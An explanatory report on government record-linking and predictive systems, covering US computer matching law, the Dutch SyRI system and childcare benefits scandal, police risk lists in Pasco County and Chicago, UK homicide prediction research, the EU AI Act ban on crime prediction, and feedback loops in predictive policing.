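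The act applies when an agency uses a computer to compare federal records with other federal, state or local records to decide who qualifies for a federal benefit or to recover money. The agencies must first sign an agreement that sets out the purpose, the legal authority, the data they will compare, the expected savings and what they know about the accuracy of the records. A board of senior officials in each federal agency must approve the agreement, normally after an analysis shows that the match is likely to pay for itself. Agreements originally lasted up to 18 months and could be extended once for a year.

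Before an agency may cut a benefit because of a match, an official has to verify the information independently. If a match turns up a savings account with $9,000 in a claimant's name, for example, the official has to confirm the amount, check whether she can use the money herself, since she might only be holding it for a relative, and find out when she had it. The agency must then send her its findings, tell her how to contest them, and wait before acting. In 1988, the minimum wait was 30 days.

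Congress loosened these rules in 1990. An agency's board can now waive independent verification if the match supplies only a person's identity and the amount of a benefit that another agency pays, and the board has high confidence in the data. The wait now depends on each programme's rules, which may allow less than 30 days. Some agencies still verify, as Ortiz (2022) notes in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, a Congressional Research Service report. States that check unemployment claims against a national directory of new hires must agree that a listing is not conclusive evidence of a job, and must confirm the job before they reduce a payment.

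The act's coverage has large gaps. According to Ortiz, it excludes:

- matches that inspectors general run for audits and investigations, which Congress exempted in 2016
- matches by the federal health department to detect fraud
- some of Social Security's matches against lists of people in jails and prisons
- comparisons with data from private companies
- comparisons that staff make by hand.

Agencies disagree about whether looking up a single applicant in another agency's database counts as matching. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, partly blamed this disagreement on unclear guidance from the White House budget office.

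Matches between two state lists seem to fall outside the act as well. The food assistance regulation, as reproduced on FindLaw, requires states to follow the act when they use the federal food agency's records. Michigan compared its benefit roll with its own police database, so the act probably did not apply. The plaintiffs won under food assistance law and the Constitution instead.

Even full coverage by the act might not have been enough. Social Security had agreements for its warrant matches and gave people notice and a right to appeal, yet suspended benefits for years on the wrong test. An official who verifies a match under the act confirms only that the fact is true, for example that there is a warrant. The agency decides whether that fact is a lawful reason to stop a payment once, for everybody, when it designs the match.

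The requirement to show savings is also weaker than it looks. Ortiz cites an agreement covering checks on people who apply for subsidised health insurance. The agency's own analysis did not show that the checks were likely to be cost-effective, but the agreement took effect anyway. The act also lets an agency's board waive the analysis. Cost savings may be the wrong standard for that programme, though, because checking citizenship and immigration status can confirm that an applicant is eligible, which helps the applicant but does not save the government money.

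### SyRI: linked records as a reason to investigate

The Dutch government linked far more kinds of records than Michigan did, but used them to choose whom to investigate. A flag from its system, SyRI (*Systeem Risicoindicatie*, or "system risk indication"), led to an inquiry and did not itself end a benefit.

SyRI grew out of cooperation between Dutch agencies that began in 2003. In one early project, investigators compared water companies' consumption figures with the living arrangements declared by welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. Unusually low water use might mean that someone lived elsewhere, perhaps with a partner whose income would reduce the benefit. In response to criticism from the Dutch data protection authority, officials moved the linking into a closed environment they called the "black box". SyRI gave the practice a legal basis from January 2014.

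The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) lists 17 categories of data that SyRI could use, including work, taxes, property, housing, debts, benefits, pensions, student finance, fines, permits, and obligations to take integration courses. The only health item was whether a person had insurance. Criminal records were not on the list, and the police could not supply data, but the police and prosecutors could ask for the results.

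A SyRI project had several steps:

1. At least two public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, asked the minister for social affairs to run a project, naming its aim, the data and the risk model.
2. A separate foundation, the Benefits Intelligence Agency, collected the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
3. Its computer compared the coded records with the risk model, a fixed set of indicators of possible fraud.
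4. The foundation decoded the records of the people and addresses that the model flagged, and sent them to analysts at the labour inspectorate.
5. The analysts decided which cases deserved investigation, and the minister sent those to the participating bodies as "risk reports".

Some of these steps protected privacy. Most people's records stayed coded throughout, and the foundation had to destroy its files within four weeks of passing on the flagged ones. But people in a risk report could find out about it only if they asked, and the minister kept the reports for up to two years. Cities could use a standard letter to tell residents that a project was coming to their neighbourhood, but it did not explain which combinations of facts would raise suspicion. The government kept the model and its indicators secret.

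Dutch agencies used SyRI or its forerunners in 22 of the 160 anti-fraud projects they ran between 2008 and 2014. Most of the completed ones covered a whole neighbourhood. From 2015 officials started five more, including projects in Rotterdam, Haarlem and Capelle aan den IJssel, and two of these had "vulnerable neighbourhoods" or "address fraud" in their names. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2019 that SyRI had not yet uncovered any fraud. By then, Rotterdam and several other municipalities had stopped using it because of the lawsuit, according to *SyRI risk profiling* by Privacy First, one of the groups that sued.

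Civil liberties groups, a national council of benefit claimants, two writers and the largest trade union federation brought the case. The government replied that the system had objective criteria and enough safeguards. The Hague District Court partly agreed, accepting that fraud undermines support for social security, that the state should use new technology to fight fraud, and that checking claims against other records serves a legitimate purpose.

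The court struck down the SyRI legislation in February 2020 for violating the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Any interference with that right must be necessary and proportionate, and the court found SyRI too opaque to check whether it was. Without access to the model, outsiders could not judge whether it needed all the records it used or whether its flags were reliable. The court also held that a state adopting a new technology has a special responsibility to balance its benefits against the right to private life.

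A successor to SyRI might pass the court's test if its model were open and it used fewer records. The judgment also shows that a system can be intrusive even when it is only advisory. SyRI did not directly stop anyone's benefits, but it examined the records of whole neighbourhoods without particular grounds for suspecting the people in them, and the court treated that as an intrusion in its own right. Michigan's system used much less information about each person but did far more harm to those it picked out.

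### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

SyRI is often confused with a separate Dutch scandal over the childcare allowance paid by the tax authority. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to score applications, and officials checked the ones that scored highest. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator, and ruled that this was discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had kept records of some 1.4 million people's dual nationality years after it should have deleted them. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

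The model therefore made officials more likely to examine foreign parents, but the consequences were so severe because of how officials then handled the cases. They often stopped payments while they investigated. If they found a missing document or an unpaid part of the childcare bill, they could demand the whole year's allowance back. The highest administrative court upheld this strict reading of the law until 2019. Tens of thousands of parents faced debts that many could not pay, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

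The tax authority kept a register of people it suspected of fraud, often on thin evidence, and shared some of the entries with other public bodies. A parent could therefore come under suspicion in one office because of an unproven note in another, and be unable to contest the note because they did not know it existed. The data protection authority fined the tax authority a further €3.7 million for the register in 2022.

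## What happens when police use welfare, school and health records?

Police forces link records to decide whom to watch, whereas benefit offices link them to decide about payments. The people police watch may have committed no new offence, or none at all. Most of these systems are advisory, because an officer still has to make the visit or the arrest, but some officers have had little freedom to ignore the advice.

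### Predicting people rather than places

Some police software forecasts where crime will happen, and commanders send patrols there. Other software scores named people, and officers may then visit them, warn them or treat them as suspects. A wrong forecast about a street mostly wastes patrol time, although residents may also face more stops, while a wrong score can bring officers back to someone's door for months.

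Serious violence is also so rare that even a much better method picks out mostly people who will never commit it. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes a hypothetical method that raises the share of future killers among the people it selects to 6 in 100,000, up from 1 in 100,000. That is a 500 percent improvement, but police would have to work with 100,000 people to prevent at most six homicides.

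### Pasco County's list of schoolchildren

Chris Nocco became sheriff of Pasco County, north of Tampa, in 2011 and set out to stop crime before it happened. His intelligence unit combined records from three sources to list children who it thought could "fall into a life of crime". In late 2020, the Tampa Bay Times revealed that the list held 420 names, drawn from middle and high schools with more than 30,000 pupils.

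| Source | What the sheriff's office used |
|---|---|
| School district | Grades, attendance, discipline |
| State child welfare database | Abuse, neglect, violence at home |
| The sheriff's own files | Custody disputes, running away, curfew violations, drugs and alcohol, friendships |

A scoring system rated each child in 16 categories as on track, at risk, off track or critical. A single D grade or three absences in a quarter made a child "at risk". Children were also rated "at risk" if they had been abused, had seen violence at home or had a parent go to prison, so being abused by a parent moved a child closer to the list.

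These thresholds are so low that the list would have held far more than 420 names if one "at risk" rating had been enough to put a child on it. The published criteria do not show how the unit combined the 16 ratings.

The sheriff's office argued that the list helped deputies stationed in schools to offer mentoring, and gave fishing trips and free clothes as examples. It said that only those deputies and one analyst could see the names, and that the list also identified children at risk of self-harm or of becoming victims. The office's 82-page manual undermines this defence. It mentions neither of those risks, describes the aim in five places as finding likely offenders, and encourages school deputies to look for "the seeds of criminal activity" in their conversations with pupils. In the summer of 2011, school deputies made hundreds of home visits to "at-risk" children. They offered help,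 but also asked about local crimes and arrested children who had broken probation or curfew orders.

The office cited a 2015 study which found that young people with several childhood traumas were more likely to become serious violent offenders. The criminologist David Kennedy, whose own work the manual cites, told the newspaper that the link was extremely weak and could not support predictions about individuals. A real link can still be useless for this purpose. Suppose that 2 percent of pupils will one day commit a serious violent crime, and that the rate is three times as high among abused children. If deputies treated every abused child as a future offender, they would be wrong about 94 in every 100. (Both figures are invented.)

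The children and their parents did not know about the list, so it is hard to tell whether it changed how deputies treated them. The schools superintendent had not known about it either. The state had opened its child welfare database to police so that they could investigate abuse and find missing children, not so that they could predict which abused children would offend.

### The visits and the lawsuit

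The home visits that led to a lawsuit came from a second list that Nocco's unit kept, of "prolific offenders". The Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted* (2020) describes how it worked. Every three months a computer scored people on their police records and produced a pool of candidates, from which analysts chose about 100. People gained points for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for merely being a suspect. Their scores also rose if they appeared in five or more police reports, including as a witness or victim.

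Deputies then went to their homes. Between September 2015 and the summer of 2020 they made more than 12,500 checks. Almost 1,000 people became targets over about five years, and at least one in ten was under 18. Police had arrested one of them, 15-year-old Rio Wojtecki, once, for stealing motorised bicycles. He already had a probation officer, but deputies visited at least 21 times in about four months. They acknowledged that he was staying out of trouble but said they had to keep checking because he was a target. A former lieutenant said that commanders asked for each squad's number of checks at the end of every shift. Analysts chose the names, but the visits then followed almost automatically.

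When families did not cooperate, deputies looked for something to punish them for. A former corporal, who was suing the office, described measuring grass with a tape measure. One teenage target's mother received a $2,500 fine for keeping five chickens. A few parents did not object, and two of the 21 families the newspaper interviewed were grateful for the help with their children.

The sheriff credited the programme with a fall in burglaries and thefts, but property crime fell by a similar amount in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, and violent crime rose only in Pasco. This comparison doesn't rule out some benefit, but it provides no evidence of one.

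Robert Jones and other residents sued the sheriff. Jones told FOX 13 News that deputies had come to his house hundreds of times in a year, arresting his son 16 times and him six times. His lawyers at the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, obtained an email in which a deputy said the goal was to get people "to move away or go to prison", according to the firm's own account of the case, *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024).

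The sheriff settled in December 2024, on the eve of the trial, and admitted that the checks on the plaintiffs had violated the US Constitution. Deputies may knock on a door as any visitor may, but these deputies had gone further, which breached the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. They had also interfered with family relationships, which the First Amendment protects, and with the plaintiffs' liberty, which the Fourteenth protects. A risk fund for Florida sheriffs would pay the $105,000 settlement, according to WFLA, a local television station. The sheriff had told the court in 2023 that he was phasing out the programme, and he now promised never to restart it. A federal court can enforce that promise. He still maintained that the approach had reduced crime, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program* (2024).

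These admissions cover what deputies did at people's homes, but not whether the sheriff could lawfully search thousands of pupils' school and child welfare records to make the other list.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago provides better evidence on whether a list of named people can reduce violence. In March 2013 its police department gave district commanders the first Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people it considered at high risk of involvement in gun violence, as victims or offenders. The Illinois Institute of Technology had built the scoring model from police data alone, so Chicago's experience does not show the effect of adding welfare, school or health records.

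The first version counted only a person's links to homicide victims. Suppose police arrest Dan and Lee together, and someone later murders Lee. Dan now has a first-degree link to a victim, and anyone police have arrested with Dan has a second-degree link. The model added up these links over five years, gave recent ones more weight, and raised the score faster as they accumulated. The score did not depend on whether Dan himself had ever been violent.

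Saunders and colleagues, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, counted the homicides in Chicago over the following year.

| Group | People | Killed | Killed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 7.0 |
| Not listed, but linked by arrest to a homicide victim | 17,754 | 64 | 3.6 |
| Arrest record, no such link | 855,527 | 253 | 0.3 |
| No criminal record | About 2 million | 85 | 0.04 |

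People on the list were much more likely to be killed than the average resident, so the score had some predictive value. But only 3 of the 426 people on the list were killed that year, out of 405 homicide victims in the city. Most victims came from the much larger group of people with an arrest record and no known link.

To test whether the list protected anyone, the researchers compared people on it with similar people who were not. Such people existed because the department had not chosen strictly by score. It included the top scorers in every district, including the quieter ones, and staff then added and removed names. The researchers weighted the 17,754 unlisted people to resemble the listed ones in age, arrests, links and other respects. The table gives the odds ratio for each outcome in the following year, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

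| Outcome | Listed people compared with similar people | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.3 to 3.9 |
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | 0.6 to 3.9 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.2 to 6.7 |
| Arrested for anything | 1.22 | 0.9 to 1.6 |
| Stopped and recorded by police | 1.48 | 1.1 to 2.0 |

The study could not establish whether the list protected people from homicide, though the usual summary is that it did not and that it led to more arrests. With three deaths among the listed people, the study could have detected only an enormous effect, and the range of estimates includes a two-thirds cut in the risk of murder. The city's monthly homicides fell after the list appeared, but the fall had started months earlier.

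The second half is true only of arrests for shootings, since arrests overall did not rise significantly. It also depends on only nine listed people and five in the comparison group. The gap between nine and five is smaller than the reported ratio of 2.88, so part of the estimate comes from the statistical adjustment. Arrests for shootings were also the only one of five measures of gun violence to differ significantly, and testing five measures makes a chance result more likely.

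The police had a plausible explanation for the rise, if it was real. They said detectives looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. In that case, the list might have helped solve crimes without preventing any. The researchers found no sign that the list made people more violent, but they could not rule this out because the date of the shooting was missing for four of the nine arrests.

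The study also cannot show whether a list would work with a proper plan behind it, because commanders received almost no instructions and most told their officers only to make contact with the people named. Nobody mentioned the list in about two thirds of the presentations the researchers observed at police management meetings. The developers later reported that 29 percent of the top 400 people on an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is a far better prediction, but it does not show that police could use it to protect anyone.

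### How the Chicago list spread

Later versions covered many more people because they scored everyone whom police had arrested within a four-year period. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the inputs to the last two versions, including shootings and assaults in which the person was the victim, age at the latest arrest, and arrests for violence and weapons. An arrest raised the score even if a court later acquitted the person.

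The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man who had stayed out of trouble for two years kept his old score. All sworn officers could look up the scores, but few had training, and some badly misunderstood them. One district commander estimated that 95 percent of scored people were gang members or associates, when 16 percent were confirmed members in the department's own data. Scores also appeared in arrest reports and reached the county sheriff, prosecutors and the mayor's office, although senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access.

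The department described the scores as a way of referring people to social support, but commanders could also use them to select people for tougher prosecution. Under one programme's rules, a person police had warned because of a score could face harsher charges at the next arrest. RAND evaluated the first version, but by the time it published the results the police were using the fifth. Nobody evaluated versions two to five while they were in use. The department shut the system down in November 2019.

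The list also left out some of the people it was supposed to protect. The department identified people by a number it gave them on arrest, so a person who had been shot but never arrested received no score, while a driver arrested for speeding could receive one.

### Britain's homicide prediction project

Probation staff in England and Wales already estimate who will reoffend using statistical formulas in OASys, the risk assessment system for prisons and probation. The formulas are advisory, but the results affect sentencing reports, prison category and supervision. In 2021 the prime minister asked the Ministry of Justice whether police data could improve the estimates for serious violence. The ministry called this work the Homicide Prediction Project and later renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment".

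The project became public in April 2025 through documents the civil liberties group Statewatch obtained under freedom of information law. According to Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system*, Greater Manchester Police shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including suspects, victims, witnesses and missing people. The data included information on mental health, addiction, self-harm, suicide and disability, which the ministry called "health markers" and expected to be strong predictors. The documents also mentioned putting the system into operation in the future.

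The ministry replied that the project was research, that it would not develop a tool for operational use, and that it had so far used only data about people with at least one conviction. Computer Weekly's *UK MoJ crime prediction algorithms raise serious concerns* reported this reply and described the data agreement, which covered the age at which a person first became a victim of crime, including domestic violence.

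The two accounts are partly compatible, because a man with a conviction may also have been a victim, and his record as a victim could then enter the model. But the difference in scale is unexplained. In the published study, local police data from Greater Manchester and the West Midlands together covered under 9 percent of 274,811 people, or about 24,000. If Greater Manchester alone shared records on at least 100,000 people, most of them were not in the analysis.

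The ministry published that study, *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, in December 2025. Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025) took people who had a conviction and a completed risk assessment before 2015 and tried to predict which of them would be convicted of serious violence in the next nine years. About 4.5 percent of the men and 1.9 percent of the women were.

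The best model for men was right 93 percent of the time, which sounds impressive until one notices that predicting "no serious violence" for everybody would have been right 95.5 percent of the time. A more useful measure is the positive predictive value, which was about one in five. Worked back from the published figures, the results for 1,000 men are roughly as follows:

| | Convicted of serious violence | Not convicted | Total |
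|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Not flagged | 37 | 925 | 962 |
| Total | 45 | 955 | 1,000 |

The model therefore missed about four in five of the men who were later convicted. Some of the flagged men may have avoided violence because probation officers were supervising them closely, so the 30 may not all have been errors. For women, only about one flag in 15 was correct.

Police data did not significantly improve the ministry's predictions, although there was too little of it to test many ideas. The useful new information came from the ministry's own prison records. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as average to commit serious violence later.

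The health data were also mostly weak predictors. No health item was among the 100 most useful predictors for men, and for women only psychological problems, including depression, ranked highly. The health items came from probation assessments and were often self-reported, so Setchi and colleagues recommend further research with better health data. The recommendation is statistically reasonable, but it means that a weak result became a reason to seek more health records, as a strong one would have.

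As of the 2025 report, the project had not produced an operational murder prediction tool, but the report encourages police forces to build their own predictors of serious violence for people with convictions, with safeguards against bias. The ministry is also exploring analytics for children and has set up an advisory panel. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice* (2026), members warned at the panel's first meeting in June that children change quickly between 11 and 15, so early trends may not continue, and that describing a child in terms of "risk" can push the child towards the justice system.

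### Police data platforms in 2026

British police forces are building general platforms that can search many kinds of record at once. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes plans to greatly increase data sharing between forces. The American company Palantir is helping develop tools that will let investigators use artificial intelligence to analyse the contents of mobile phones and process sensitive data.

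Under British police law, data about health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sex life count as "sensitive", and police may process them without consent only when strictly necessary. This limit is hard to apply to phones, because a phone may hold messages to a doctor, a school and a benefit office. Police who extract its contents can therefore obtain health and welfare information that no agency agreed to share.

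Before a police force starts a high-risk use of personal data, it must write a data protection impact assessment, which sets out what it will do, why it is necessary and how it will limit the harm. The Metropolitan Police wrote one for its pilot of Palantir's Foundry software. Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) found that the document exposed gaps in how the force was handling surveillance, transparency and consultation with its staff. These assessments cannot show whether a platform prevents crime, but they let outsiders compare what a force promised with what it does. Statewatch could make that comparison for the homicide project only after making freedom of information requests.

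### The case for sharing

The strongest argument for giving police access to other agencies' records is that it can help them recognise victims. Suppose that a drug gang is using a 14-year-old boy to carry packages to another town. His school notices absences, a hospital treats a knife wound, a social worker knows that he goes missing, and police find him at a railway station with £400. Each fact alone has an ordinary explanation. If police see only the money, they may treat him as a dealer. If they see all the records, they have reason to suspect that adults are exploiting him, which could keep him out of court. In Pasco County, however, police would have treated similar facts as signs that he would become a criminal.

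British policy partly reflects this argument. Since 2022 the law has required public bodies to work together on the causes of serious violence. The ministry has also tested a dashboard that shows probation staff a person's probation, prison and police records together. Its youth justice panel agreed that disconnected systems make it harder to recognise a child's needs early. Some members said that identifying a child is pointless if no service has the capacity to help.

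The best evaluation of sharing health records with police comes from Cardiff, where hospital staff asked people injured in violence where it had happened and what weapon the attacker had used. The hospital removed names and passed the answers to the police and the council, which used them to adjust patrols and deal with problem bars. Florence, Shepherd and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2011 that hospital admissions for violence fell from 7 to 5 a month for every 100,000 residents, while they rose from 5 to 8 in similar cities. The study is good evidence for sharing information about places, but it does not support building lists of people.

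The best evidence on named children comes from a trial in Colorado. Grimon and Mills found fewer injuries among children whose files came with a risk score. But child protection workers used that score, and the records stayed within the welfare system. The trial gives no evidence that children would benefit if the same records went to a sheriff.

### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits using AI to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime if the system relies solely on profiling the person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour, health or finances. The Act's preamble gives examples of characteristics that cannot justify a prediction on their own, including nationality,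 place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined.

The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether somebody is involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Detectives who have a witness and a fingerprint may therefore use software to help evaluate a suspect, but they may not use it to generate suspicion from a person's background.

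The word "solely" makes the ban hard to apply, because a police force could argue that its predictions do not rest solely on profiling if an officer reviews each name or the model also includes a past conviction. Under the European Commission's guidelines, published the same month, such additional elements must be real and meaningful, so having an officer approve every name would not be enough. But the Act classes tools that assess the risk of offending "not solely" from profiling as high-risk rather than forbidden, along with tools that assess past criminal behaviour. A force can use these tools if it meets requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. An OASys-style formula that a probation officer combines with interviews would probably be high-risk but permitted.

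The guidelines apply the ban to several imagined cases. In one, which resembles the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a tax authority picks out possible tax criminals using factors such as dual nationality and number of children. In another, police score children partly on the risk levels of their siblings, friends and parents, then monitor those with high scores. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

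The Act's ban might not cover Pasco's school list, although the list looks like a clear target. The Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and Pasco's rule that a D grade makes a child "at risk" seems to be of that kind. The plaintiffs' lawyers called the sheriff's other algorithm a "glorified Excel spreadsheet". The ban might not cover Chicago's first list either, because it concerns only the risk of committing an offence. Chicago's model estimated the risk of being murdered, though detectives apparently used the list to look for suspects.

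## How do decisions feed back into the records?

Pasco County's computer gave people points for each arrest, and deputies then visited the highest scorers at home. Whenever a visit ended in an arrest, that person's score went up. In a feedback loop like this, a decision based on records creates new records that make the same decision more likely. Researchers have studied such loops most closely in place-based predictive policing, which forecasts where crimes will happen. Officers who use these forecasts still choose where to go.

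A victim may report a burglary no matter where police patrolled that day, but drug possession mostly enters police files when an officer finds it. Bryant, Azhar and colleagues (2015) noted in *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial*, a study of software that London's Metropolitan Police tested, that the companies selling it rarely discuss the chance that extra patrols will raise an area's recorded crime.

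### Two areas and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the loop with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn starts with a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each in B. Every day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the officer goes to the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. No ball is added for the area the officer didn't visit.

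Suppose both areas have the same amount of crime, and the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to either. The records start at 60 for A and 40 for B because police used to patrol A more. Over the next 100 days, the officer makes about 60 visits to A and records 6 crimes, and makes 40 visits to B and records 4. The totals become 66 and 44, which is still a 60 to 40 split, and the expected split stays the same however long this continues. The new records seem to confirm the old ones, although both areas have the same amount of crime.

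Luck moves the split a little before it settles permanently at a value that depends on the starting records. With 60 and 40 starting records, A's long-run share will usually fall between 50 and 69 percent. With only 6 and 4, it could fall anywhere from about 30 to 86 percent, because a few early finds have more influence.

The result is more extreme if crime rates differ even slightly. If the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, B should receive 52 percent of patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually receives all of them. Each visit to B is slightly more likely than a visit to A to add a ball, and each ball added for B makes further visits there more likely.

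The proof shows where the split in patrols ends up but not how fast it gets there, and the shift can be extremely slow. Under the same rules, if the split starts at 60 to 40 in A's favour, B would catch up only after roughly 65,000 visits and would reach 90 percent of patrols only after trillions of recorded crimes. The shift is much faster if police discard old records, because those records slow it down. If each year's patrols follow only the previous year's records, the ratio of visits to B over visits to A grows by 10 percent a year.

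| Years | Share of patrols sent to B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 28 | 91% |
| 50 | 99% |

A larger difference in crime speeds this up. If B had twice as much crime as A, it would receive more than 95 percent of patrols after five years, instead of the correct two thirds.

Crimes that residents report make the loop much weaker, because reports come in from both areas wherever the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for the long-run split of patrols when police count both reported crimes and those they discover themselves. If the two kinds have equal weight and residents report crime at its true rate, B ends up with 53.6 percent of patrols in the 10 and 11 percent example, barely above the correct 52.4 percent. If B has twice the crime, it gets 73 percent when it should get 67. The runaway result therefore applies much more to crimes that police mostly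 discover themselves, such as drug possession, than to burglary.

### Throwing records away to fix the loop

Ensign and colleagues' correction is to discard some of the crimes that officers find. After a find, someone draws another ball, and the new record goes into the urn only if that ball has the other area's colour. The chances of adding a record on a given day are then:

$$P(\text{new record in A})=\frac{n_A}{N}\,\lambda_A\,\frac{n_B}{N}\qquad P(\text{new record in B})=\frac{n_B}{N}\,\lambda_B\,\frac{n_A}{N}$$

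Here *n* is the number of balls for each area, *N* is the total, and λ is the chance that a visit finds a crime. Everything except λ is the same in both expressions, so new records arrive in proportion to crime. In the example with equal crime, police keep 40 percent of the 6 finds in A and 60 percent of the 4 finds in B, or 2.4 from each. A's share of the records falls from 60 to 59.5 percent and keeps falling towards 50. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

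The correction changes only the data that go into the software, so a police force could use it without access to the company's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it on the published algorithm of PredPol, the best-known American product, with data from Oakland, California. They simulated a year of patrols 300 times. The split of patrols between two districts varied widely from run to run without the correction but stayed near the correct split with it, though the results were still noisy.

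The correction assumes that officers find crime, and residents report it, at its true rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues concede that it might fail otherwise. If officers search people more readily in A than in B, each visit to A yields more records for the same amount of crime, and adjusting for the number of visits does not remove that bias. The correction also requires police to know which records came from patrols. The news organisation The Markup says in *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) that the crime reports it analysed from Plainfield, New Jersey, did not show this.

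### Oakland, simulated

Researchers need a measure of crime from outside the police to show that police records skew software's results. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated drug use in Oakland by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the census. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police records of drug crime were about 200 times as dense in two clusters of mostly poor, non-white neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

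They then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm treats crimes like earthquakes, each of which raises the risk of aftershocks nearby:

$$\lambda_r(t)=\mu_r+\sum_{t_i<t}\theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

The predicted rate in map square *r* on day *t* is a background rate, μ, plus a contribution from each crime recorded there. θ and ω determine the initial size of the contribution from a crime on day *tᵢ*, and ω determines how fast it fades. The algorithm doesn't use race or income, but the records reflect both indirectly. The algorithm would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

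In that result, the software copied a bias, but there was no feedback loop because the forecasts had no effect on the records. To simulate a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20 percent more crime in every square they targeted, and added the extra crimes to the data. The gap between the forecasts for targeted squares and the rest then kept widening. This follows from the assumed 20 percent, and the simulation doesn't show whether real officers would find that much more.

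Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that people do not always use drugs where they live. HRDAG replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that it chose drugs because health surveys provide an independent check, that about 65 percent of the incidents were for possession, and that most drug use happens indoors. It also argued, correctly, that the feedback result holds even if its map of drug users is wrong. The objection about PredPol's purpose is more serious, because records of drug possession depend on patrols far more than records of the thefts that police normally use the software to forecast.

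### The Los Angeles trial

The Los Angeles Police Department tested the algorithm on real patrols between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers in three divisions received a map with twenty boxes, each 500 feet on a side, and patrolled them when they had time. The algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a crime analyst picked them on the others. The officers did not know which method had been used.

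*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on days when an algorithm chose the boxes with arrests on days when it did not. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower on the algorithm's days, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled. The researchers attribute this increase to accurate forecasts, since those boxes also had more crime.

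| Division | Days compared | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 124 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 152 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 234 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The trial was mainly meant to test whether the algorithm reduced crime. At average patrol times, crime fell by 7.4 percent with the algorithm and 3.5 percent with the analysts, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of evaluations, overstates the result by calling the 7.4 percent drop a significant reduction compared with the analysts' patrols.

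### Why the simulation and the trial can both be right

The Los Angeles software forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims mostly report. A drug arrest inside a box did not enter the next day's forecast, so the trial largely left out the link that drives the loop in Oakland. Brantingham and colleagues make the same distinction, and say pessimism may be warranted if software uses arrests or crimes that officers have discretion to pursue.

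The trial's design also made a feedback loop hard to detect. It switched between the algorithm and an analyst from day to day within the same division, and records from both kinds of day went into the same files, so a difference between the two methods' records could not build up. The analysts presumably worked from those files too. If the records already over-represented some neighbourhoods, both maps would have sent officers there, and comparing the two methods would not have revealed the problem. The trial can show whether using the algorithm instead of an analyst changed who was arrested that day, but not what several years of either method would do to the records.

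*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Traditional hot spots policing, which sends officers wherever past crime clusters, also developed a feedback loop. PredPol's method was on average fairer and more accurate, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer run. In some versions the patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. A loop amplifies whatever pattern the records start with, so the resulting bias may differ from what critics expect.

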